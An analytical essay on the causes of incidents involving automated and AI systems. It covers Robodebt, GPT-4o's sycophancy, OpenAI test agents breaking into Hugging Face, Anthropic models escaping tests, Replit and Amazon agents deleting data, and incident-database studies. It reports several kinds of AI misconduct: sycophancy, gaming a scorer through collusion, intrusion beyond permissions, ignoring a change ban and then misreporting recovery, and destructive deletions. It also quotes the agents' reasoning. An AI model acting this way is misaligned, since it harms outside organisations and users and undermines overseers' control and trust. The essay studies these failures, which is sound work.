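The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts was raised against more than 400,000 people, but the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the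 Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

These debts were mainly a failure of governance. The computer did what officials had built it to do, which was to use averages for a benefit that the law tied to fortnightly income. The test of imagining another organisation with the same system gives a mixed result here. Another agency that installed the software would also get the averaging rule, which suggests a technical defect, but an annual figure would do no harm if that agency paid a benefit based on annual income.

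Several institutions might have stopped the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined the roles of government lawyers, an appeals tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner's office. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Australia's Prime Minister said ministers had dismissed or ignored repeated warnings. His government had an interest in blaming its predecessor, but the tribunal decisions are independent evidence that officials could have known of the problem.

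Reason's model captures the number of defences that failed, but it suggests that people had not noticed the gaps in them, whereas the tribunal had repeatedly identified the hazard. Perrow's theory fits badly, because anyone could do the calculation by hand and there were more than four years in which to intervene. Leveson's approach fits best, because nobody enforced the limit that a debt must rest on what a person actually earned each fortnight, and the people who could have changed the scheme did not act on the feedback from the tribunal's decisions.

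Requiring evidence of fortnightly earnings before demanding any money would have prevented the false debts. Changing the law to permit averaging would have made the scheme legal, but Mia would still have received a bill for money she did not owe. A human reviewer who only checked that the computer had applied the formula correctly would not have helped her either.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, a tendency AI researchers call *sycophancy*. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy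 in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to the model's training. In reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

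For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. Training favours flattery once *w* exceeds one third. Two changes that each added 0.2 to *w* would each pass a test on their own, but together they would raise *w* from zero to 0.4 and reward flattery.

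OpenAI had several checks in place before launch. Its standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process had no test for it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

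The A/B tests were a weak defence because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during testing too. The same preference weakened both the reward signal and the tests, a dependence that Reason's picture of separate slices hides. The testers were judging something else, so their vague doubts were more valuable than the small number of testers suggests.

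OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see something was wrong, so they changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The full rollback took about a day. Reversing the release limited the harm, but it could not undo any decisions users had already made on ChatGPT's advice.

Delaying the launch to investigate the testers' doubts would have prevented the harm if the investigation had found the flaw. A sycophancy test that the model had to pass before launch would have been more reliable. Training the model without users' ratings might also have worked, but OpenAI did not report retraining it that way. The rollback shows that the harmful behaviour came with the new model, but not which training change produced it. The model's learned tendency to flatter was a technical defect, and launching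 without a test for it was a failure of governance. Correcting either would have prevented most of the harm to users.

### What case inquiries cannot show

Each inquiry had a different purpose, which affected the causes it emphasised. The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and lawyers cannot use its reports in civil claims for damages. The Australian inquiry examined individual conduct, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people the inquiry had referred to it (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). Wei and Heim found that systems for reporting incidents rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because people report less openly when they fear punishment. OpenAI investigated itself and chose what to disclose, although Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the company's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

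No inquiry of this kind can show how common a cause is. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, even though it seldom checked. Nobody knows how many others broke it or how far they drove without hitting anyone, so the Tempe crash cannot show how much phone use increased the risk. The crash was also unlike most of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded involving test cars in autonomous mode, since in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

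OpenAI's decision is also hard to judge without the missing figures. Suppose one update in twenty has a serious flaw and testers express doubts about 90% of the flawed ones. If they express doubts about half of the sound updates too, an update that worries them has a 9% chance of being seriously flawed. If they express doubts about 4% of the sound ones, the chance is 54%, and launching looks reckless. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had worried about updates that turned out well.

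## Investigations of AI agents that exceeded their permissions

AI agents sometimes exceed their permissions, which neither Uber's software nor the Robodebt computer did. An agent's written reasoning can show that it recognised a limit before crossing it. Investigators then have to explain why the agent chose to cross the limit and how its setup made that possible.

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes this as the most severe case of its kind that the company has found among its models. OpenAI first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to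 solve hard tasks.

### The causes OpenAI names

In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI blames the agents' conduct on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks were impossible, the models rarely gave up, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. No model has ever solved 198 of them (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This supports OpenAI's view that hopeless tasks led agents to look for other routes, although tasks that were merely very hard might have had the same effect.

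Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI found that a model was more likely to join the message board the longer it was allowed to work on a task.

OpenAI also traces the conduct to reinforcement learning. Cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the research model, and the training sometimes rewarded it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the library and earned the reward. Other training tasks were impossible by accident, for example because the agent could not reach a file it needed. An agent that used forbidden means to get around such an obstacle could still earn the reward, which taught the model to look for workarounds.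 During one run, forbidden probing of the surrounding infrastructure became more common. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

These learned tendencies are technical defects, but the safeguards around the agents were also weak. OpenAI concludes that it needed several independent barriers, so that the failure of one would not expose other systems. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that steer its commercial products and without the second model that reviews risky actions in its coding tool. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of some models, but it focused more on its staff's use of coding agents than on research tests.

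After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

Making agents a hundred times less likely to attack an outside system may not be enough when thousands of them can share what one discovers. Suppose better instructions reduce the share of agents that would attack from 5% to 0.05%. Among 20,000 independent agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 1,000 to 10, but the chance of at least one is still above 99.99%. These figures are hypothetical, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents, so it also needed barriers to stop them from helping one another.

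### The warnings OpenAI missed

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some earlier signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI records none |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity, which responders link to the hacking test and a message board | On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test |
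| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an intruder has administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline, repairs it and resumes hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and stops the test |

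On 5 July OpenAI had its best opportunity to prevent the intrusion. Its staff knew that something had taken control of an internal service, and they had already stopped some of the work. But they treated the event as a software fault, repaired it, and restarted the tests two days later. The repair changed what the agents could reach but not how they tended to behave, and by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. Some ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board existed.

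Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Responders had noticed the message board on 27 June, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that it existed or grasp its significance. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause or end a test after a sign of misalignment. It has also changed its default for the most severe alerts, so that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under a rule like that, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop.

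California has since sued OpenAI. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and ran them in a flawed environment with too little supervision. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, of which it had made 27 public. These are claims by one side in a lawsuit.

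If the figure of 80 is right, how much it matters for assigning blame depends on when the incidents happened and how they ended. Dozens of earlier escapes would have made a serious one easier to foresee. But if nearly all had ended harmlessly, an engineer on call in June might reasonably have considered one more alert routine. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff investigated and found harmless.

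### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to examine the agents' conduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the researchers found that about 1,200 of them used the board and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

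Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that a scorer would study their transcripts and fail any agent that had used a forbidden method. Their main purpose in entering Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it, not to steal the answers.

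The inference was wrong because OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The lack of a check also makes the number of unsolved tasks harder to interpret. The test's creators estimate that an agent cannot break into 30 to 40% of the target programs through the specified weakness, yet OpenAI's models have produced correct answers for all but 22% of the tasks. Either the estimate is too high or some models reached correct answers by another route that the scoring did not detect.

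Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping other agents; many agents fell into several groups. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents. The researchers had no time to check these classifications closely, but the finding matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

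The scoring may have encouraged cheating in another way. An agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or the scorer caught it cheating, according to an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* describes the analysis, relaying an article in Fortune.

Suppose success earns 1 point, failure earns 0, and a cheat goes undetected with probability *p*. On an impossible task, honesty earns nothing and cheating earns *p* on average, so an agent that pursues only its score has nothing to lose. If detection cost the agent *c* points, cheating would be worthwhile only when

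*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With a penalty of 4 points, the agent would need a more than 80% chance of going undetected. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one of several causes. The missing penalty cannot explain why the agents pursued the score so hard, since this kind of test measures a model and does not normally train it.

The agents understood that they were exceeding their permissions. Their instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered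 alerting a human, but none tried.

A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. A second declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using the access it had. A third asked the board whether to email a researcher for private data. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the email was never sent.

That veto resembles authority because one agent treated another's decision as final. Agents on the board assigned work, declared holds and issued vetoes, and others often complied, though nobody at OpenAI had given any of them a right to decide. The agents could state the limits that humans had set, but those limits rarely determined what they did.

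These findings depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to review it. They found that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, so its summaries may be too favourable to them.

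### The questions an independent inquiry should answer

In late July, METR called on AI companies to track incidents of this kind and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the questions METR wants such investigations to answer about what the agents did and how they came to behave that way. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood mostly answered questions about what the agents did.

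| METR's question | Answer from METR and Redwood |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | The research model for about 95% of the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5% |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | They moved from seeking help with impossible tasks to seeking ways to deceive the scorer |
| Did they try to deceive people? | Rarely, though they often tried to deceive automated checks |
| Did different agents collude? | Yes, on a large scale |
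| Would they have done worse in other circumstances? | Outside the agreed scope |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | Outside the agreed scope |
| Would the company's planned remedies address the causes? | Outside the agreed scope |

The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier events in training, and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. At OpenAI's request, the investigators added a question about whether the nature of the test had contributed. They took no payment, but used about US$400,000 of free computing credits from the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of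 their drafting decisions.

Only OpenAI has explained how training produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. The claims are somewhat credible because a company gains little by admitting that its own training rewarded cheating. But OpenAI chose which training runs to describe, and it published trends from them without the data others would need to check them.

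METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, recreate similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. It also suggests *ablation*, removing part of the training data to learn how that part affected behaviour. In this case, researchers could train one copy of the model with the tasks that had rewarded forbidden probing and one without them, then give both the same impossible task. This experiment would intervene on the model, but a full investigation could take weeks or months.

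Nobody could rerun the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it prevented the most informative experiments. METR proposes requiring companies to preserve such a model somewhere secure where investigators could still test it.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes a related case for what it calls model forensics. A harmful action does not by itself establish that a model is misaligned, because the model may have acted for a benign reason. Researchers who have followed up on worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident rule out the simplest benign explanation, that the agents thought they had permission. They do not show whether the agents would have behaved the same way if the task had been solvable and there had been no other agents to encourage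 them.

### Three readings of the incident

OpenAI faults its models' alignment as well as its own security. The evidence supports both explanations, but not the claim that the circumstances were rare. The July attack was exceptional in scale, but agents had been leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet since May. On 19 July, agents running on a third model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own services, using material that earlier agents had left behind. In September, OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had meddled with US government websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

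DeBardeleben and Ranjit Singh, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, instead blame the conditions the company created. DeBardeleben objects to the word "rogue", which American senators used in the title of a 30 September hearing on AI agent attacks. METR's president told the senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Many of those facts support DeBardeleben and Singh's view. OpenAI chose to switch off the classifiers, its staff let the test continue in June, and its own experiments suggest that ordinary product instructions would have made such attacks far less likely.

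The agents' instructions excluded the methods they used, which fits poorly with DeBardeleben's suggestion that such agents may only be pursuing their assigned task. Some agents even volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn about the scorer. One with a large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents that did this were no longer simply pursuing the task OpenAI had assigned them. The accountability asymmetry DeBardeleben describes doesn't explain this behavior either, because having nothing to lose gives an agent no reason to help its peers.

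Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, puts more emphasis on the agents' own conduct. The transcripts support this emphasis, since many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds but few held back because of it.

However, some agents declined, so the tendency did not decide every case, and the surroundings influenced many of those that joined. Another agent had directly assigned work to about a quarter of the 100 agents in the classified sample, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in certain settings. The 90% participation rate also covers only agents already on the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. Most of the rest may never have found it, so nobody knows how many would have refused.

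Comparing the two models might help to separate the effects of their tendencies from those of their surroundings, but figures for each model's share of all the agents OpenAI launched are missing. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5% of the agents involved. If it ran 10% of all the agents launched, its agents were about half as likely to join as the research model's. If it ran 2%, they were more than twice as likely. OpenAI withheld some details of the launch as commercially sensitive.

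OpenAI could probably have prevented this intrusion by changing the conditions alone, because the agents that carried it out came from tests it launched after the 5 July warning. Nobody has tested whether a better-behaved model would have stayed within its permissions under the same poor conditions. Controlled experiments, such as those of the UK AI Security Institute, are better suited to finding out.

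### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic

Anthropic began reviewing its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. TechFeed, relaying an article in Runtime Wire, reports that the company examined 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations. The prompt had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a connection open in an environment run by Irregular, a security contractor. Anthropic had also switched off its usual misuse classifiers and monitoring.

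At first, these models' conduct was easier to excuse than that of OpenAI's agents, because they had false information about where they were. Shah and colleagues would class an attack on a real company as a mistake if the model believed the company was part of an exercise. But Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had probably reached a real system. The prompt doesn't explain what it did after that, which looks more like misalignment.

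Six of the 141,006 runs led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. The total includes runs in which no connection was open, so this rate does not measure how likely a model is to leave a test when it can. If only 60 runs had an open connection, for example, the rate among them would be one in ten. A useful rate would count only the runs in which the model could leave the test, and would separate those in which it realised that the target was real.

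Cases at Meta and Google also involved Irregular. This does not by itself show that Irregular's environments were the main cause, because the developers also train their models in similar ways. A shared contractor is still an obvious place to look for a common fault, and one fix there could protect all of the developers.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also attempted to break into or interfere with federal, state and local government websites. According to Engadget, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been instructed to carry out example tasks on random web pages when it found a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 requested a token from a state agency's website that would have let it collect data without paying the required fee.

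The false tip was due in large part to how Anthropic set the task. Anthropic told a model to try things out on live pages, where submitted forms go to real people. The attempt to avoid a fee depended more on the model, because the task was only to answer a question about statistics and the model could have respected the charge as a limit. Anthropic has since dropped some of these tests, moved others offline and restricted its agents' internet tools. It also says it has built software that detects and blocks such behaviour. Moving a test offline would have prevented either event without any change to the model, but it doesn't help customers whose agents have to use live websites.

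Anthropic has asked METR to investigate its hacking incidents independently, according to TechFeed. METR published a report about the company on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the report covers the use of AI in Anthropic's research and is separate from that investigation.

### Deletions at Replit and Amazon

Agents can also exceed their permissions in ordinary work. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes without his approval. Fortune reported at the time that the agent deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

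Like the wholesaler's manager, Lemkin had the right to decide, but his ban on changes existed only as an instruction that the agent could ignore. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. This separation would have protected the records whichever model was running, but it would not have corrected the agent's false statement about recovery, which could have led a less persistent customer to give up on recoverable data.

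In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a service run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had been down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let the company's coding tool, Kiro, make changes. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and attributes the outage to user error. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the outage affected a single service in one region, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

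Amazon's reply explains why any tool could have deleted the environment, but not why this one did when an engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a smaller repair. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which fits its explanation but would also be a sensible precaution against a tool that makes drastic choices.

| Case | Defect alleged in the system | Condition that failed | Who says so | Independence |
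|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Learned cheating and willingness to exceed the task | Isolation, monitoring and response to warnings | OpenAI, with METR and Redwood on the agents' motives | Outside researchers, but with a limited scope and no access to the main model |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, disclosed July 2026 | One model continued after recognising a probable real system | Isolation from the internet | Anthropic | Company's own review, with a METR investigation requested |
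| Anthropic's other tests, disclosed October 2026 | Models misused government websites | Tests ran on live websites | Anthropic | Company's own review, though police confirmed the false tip |
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent ignored a ban on changes and misreported recovery | Separation of live and development data | Lemkin and Replit | Customer and vendor, both directly involved |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Tool chose to delete an environment | Limits on an engineer's permissions | Unnamed sources for the defect, Amazon for the permissions | Newspaper is independent, Amazon sells the tool |

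In most of these cases, the company that supplied the agent also supplied much of the evidence about it. The company's interests affect how much weight its account deserves, though they don't make the account false. OpenAI's admission about its training went against its interests, whereas Amazon's explanation protects a product it sells. Amazon could strengthen its case by publishing how often engineers with the same permissions had deleted an environment without Kiro's help.

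## What databases of AI incidents show about causes

Detailed inquiries can explain single incidents but cannot show which causes are common. Public databases hold hundreds or thousands of AI incidents, and two research groups have sorted large samples of them by cause. One group attributed about 24% of its sample to technical failures of the model, and the other about 15%. Many of the human causes in the two studies have nothing to do with anyone losing control of a system, so these figures are weaker evidence for blaming governance than they seem.

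### How a case enters a database

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to include it. They look for "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, and group reports of the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025.

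The AIAAIC Repository also accepts public submissions and reviews them by hand, but its scope is wider, covering incidents and controversies that involve AI, algorithms or automation. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) object to its entry about smog from gas turbines at a data centre, because no AI application caused the smog. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to collect incidents from news articles, so it gathers many more cases with less human checking.

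The original news story or the database's summary may name an incident's cause, but neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC had a standard field for cause or severity when Agarwal and Nene compared them in September 2024. Most causes in the published statistics therefore come from people who read the entries later and classified them.

### Goals, methods and failures

The AI Incident Database hosts a scheme for classifying the causes of incidents, which Pittaras and McGregor (2022) describe in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. Annotators record the system's goal, the method it used and the technical failure that caused the harm. For example, the goal might be face recognition, the method a neural network, and the failure distributional bias, meaning unrepresentative training data. Outsiders nearly always know the goal and can often find out the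 method, but they seldom know the exact cause. Experts therefore infer likely causes, and annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential".

The scheme has no labels for governance. For the wholesaler incident, an annotator could record that the agent was supposed to remove duplicates and that it misclassified live accounts, but not that its login was too broad or that the manager was watching eleven other jobs. A count of these labels would show a technical failure behind every incident, even if narrower permissions would have prevented them all. Such a count cannot help decide between technical and governance explanations.

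The database also hosts a scheme from MIT that records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it was caused before or after deployment. The scheme can identify a human cause, but it would distinguish a fraudster from a careless IT engineer only by intent. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the database offers several schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

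### Who responds after an incident

Richards and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to study who responds to harm rather than what causes it. They sorted 962 incidents by whether the developer and the deployer were known, and by who was harmed. Two of them labelled the harmed groups and checked each other's labels. In almost 45% of incidents, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, so it should have been fairly clear who was accountable for the harm.

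The database defines a response as an official statement about an incident that a developer or deployer has volunteered. Its editors had tagged 163 reports, on 48 incidents, as responses, but only five met this definition. The others mostly contained reactions from victims and politicians, or comments that companies had given to journalists. The five official statements promised improvement without explaining what the companies had learned or would change.

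Incidents with a single developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither was known, mostly deepfakes, made up 9% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a response. Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to greater accountability. The percentages support this conclusion less well than the lack of official statements does, because when the people behind a deepfake are unknown, any response has to come from somebody else.

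Some of those who commented to journalists shifted the blame. A program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice, blaming how the program was used for what the hospital could call a defect. The database records both positions but provides no way to decide between them.

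### Technical and human causes

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video, using 14 failure types. The types are grouped by whether the problem arose in the system's design, development and evaluation, release or use. Two coders practised on a tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest independently and met regularly to resolve disagreements. They could give an incident as many failure types as applied.

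*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 was harmed or could plausibly have been. It assigned each incident only the failure type most directly involved in the harm. Its categories include organisational and governance failures, which Li and colleagues did not treat as a separate group.

| | Li and colleagues | Jiao and colleagues |
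|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 499 with generative AI | 1,331 involving children |
| Sources | AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | OECD monitor (86%), AIAAIC (11%) and AI Incident Database (4%) |
| Failure types per incident | As many as applied | One |
| Coder agreement | Coders discussed and resolved all disagreements | Alpha of 0.67 on a sample of 150, before discussion |
| Model or technical failure | 24% | 15% |
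| Design, including data collection | 22% | No separate group |
| Release | 2% | No separate group |
| Use or misuse | 60% | 22% |
| Human, organisational or contextual failure in deployment | No separate group | 59% |
| Privacy and data handling | Partly under design | 4% |

The percentages for Li and colleagues add up to 108% because some incidents fall into more than one group.

Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement in the table, compares how often coders disagreed with how often they would have disagreed by chance:

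α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Coders choosing at random, but using each failure type as often as Jiao and colleagues did, would disagree on about 82% of cases. An alpha of 0.67 therefore implies that the actual coders disagreed on roughly 27%, or about 40 of the 150. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only from an alpha above 0.8, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional.

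The percentages for the broad groups may be more reliable than the alpha suggests. Coders had the most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Both types in each pair belong to the same group, so confusing them would not change the group's total.

### Why the percentages differ

The two studies' figures differ most for use, at 60% and 22%, but they measure different things. Li and colleagues included 80 cases of undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as passing off AI-generated work as human, as well as 198 cases of malicious use. They studied only generative AI, which people can use to make deepfakes. In their sample, malicious use was the most common failure for systems producing images, video or audio, while hallucination (presenting false claims as fact) was common for those producing text. A sample with more text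 systems would probably have shown a larger share of technical failures.

Researchers also draw the boundary between technical and human causes in different places. Li and colleagues class "failure to comply with contextual norms" under development and evaluation. This type covers systems that produce gibberish or otherwise fail to meet users' expectations. Jiao and colleagues class a similarly named type, "violation of contextual norms", as a human, organisational or contextual failure. It is their most common type, with 398 incidents. One of their examples is My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to an app with many young users, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

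The chatbot would be just as ready to discuss those topics if another company installed it, but offering it to children was Snap's decision. A coder classifying the incident could reasonably blame either. If all 398 incidents counted as technical, the technical share in this study would rise from 15% to 45%. The 146 incidents that Jiao and colleagues attribute to overreliance or misleadingly human-like design could also count as technical, because such a design comes with the product, and adding them would raise the share to 56%. Many of these incidents do involve poor deployment decisions, so 56% is probably too high, but the range shows that the way incidents are classified can determine which cause appears to dominate.

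Differences in definition therefore explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. They could also partly explain why Li and colleagues' results differ from those of an earlier analysis of 639 incidents, in which most harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute this contrast to the difference between generative and older AI. They may be right, but the earlier analysis also differed in method, because its researchers used language models to classify the incidents.

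Neither study measures how often people lose control of work they have delegated. Malicious use accounts for 40% of the incidents in Li and colleagues' study and 17% in the other. A student who uses an image generator to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, for example, has control of the tool. These incidents show that someone should restrict such tools, but they do little to explain why an agent would exceed its permissions.

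The failure types closest to poor oversight are rare in both studies. Li and colleagues found 23 cases of improper use, in which someone relied on AI for professional work without properly checking it. In Jiao and colleagues' study, the three most common types account for 771 of the 779 incidents in the human and organisational group, so inadequate oversight accounts for at most eight, or 0.6% of the whole sample. Oversight probably failed more often than these figures suggest. News stories rarely describe who was supposed to check a system, and even when they do, the rule of one failure type per incident can exclude poor oversight.

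### Causes hidden by the coding

In 2025 an AI system at a school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a failure of the system's reliability, so it adds to their total of technical failures. They attributed the incident's severity to the procedure around the system and noted that no human had to confirm the alert before the police responded, but they did not count the lack of this requirement as a cause.

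Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised the habit of choosing the cause closest to the harm. Coders who do this will tend to blame the system when an AI agent deletes a database, and the user when someone uses an image generator for blackmail. They will usually pass over decisions about permissions or staffing made weeks earlier. If most incidents need both a faulty model and weak conditions, as in the earlier invented example, coders who can record only one cause have to leave out the other.

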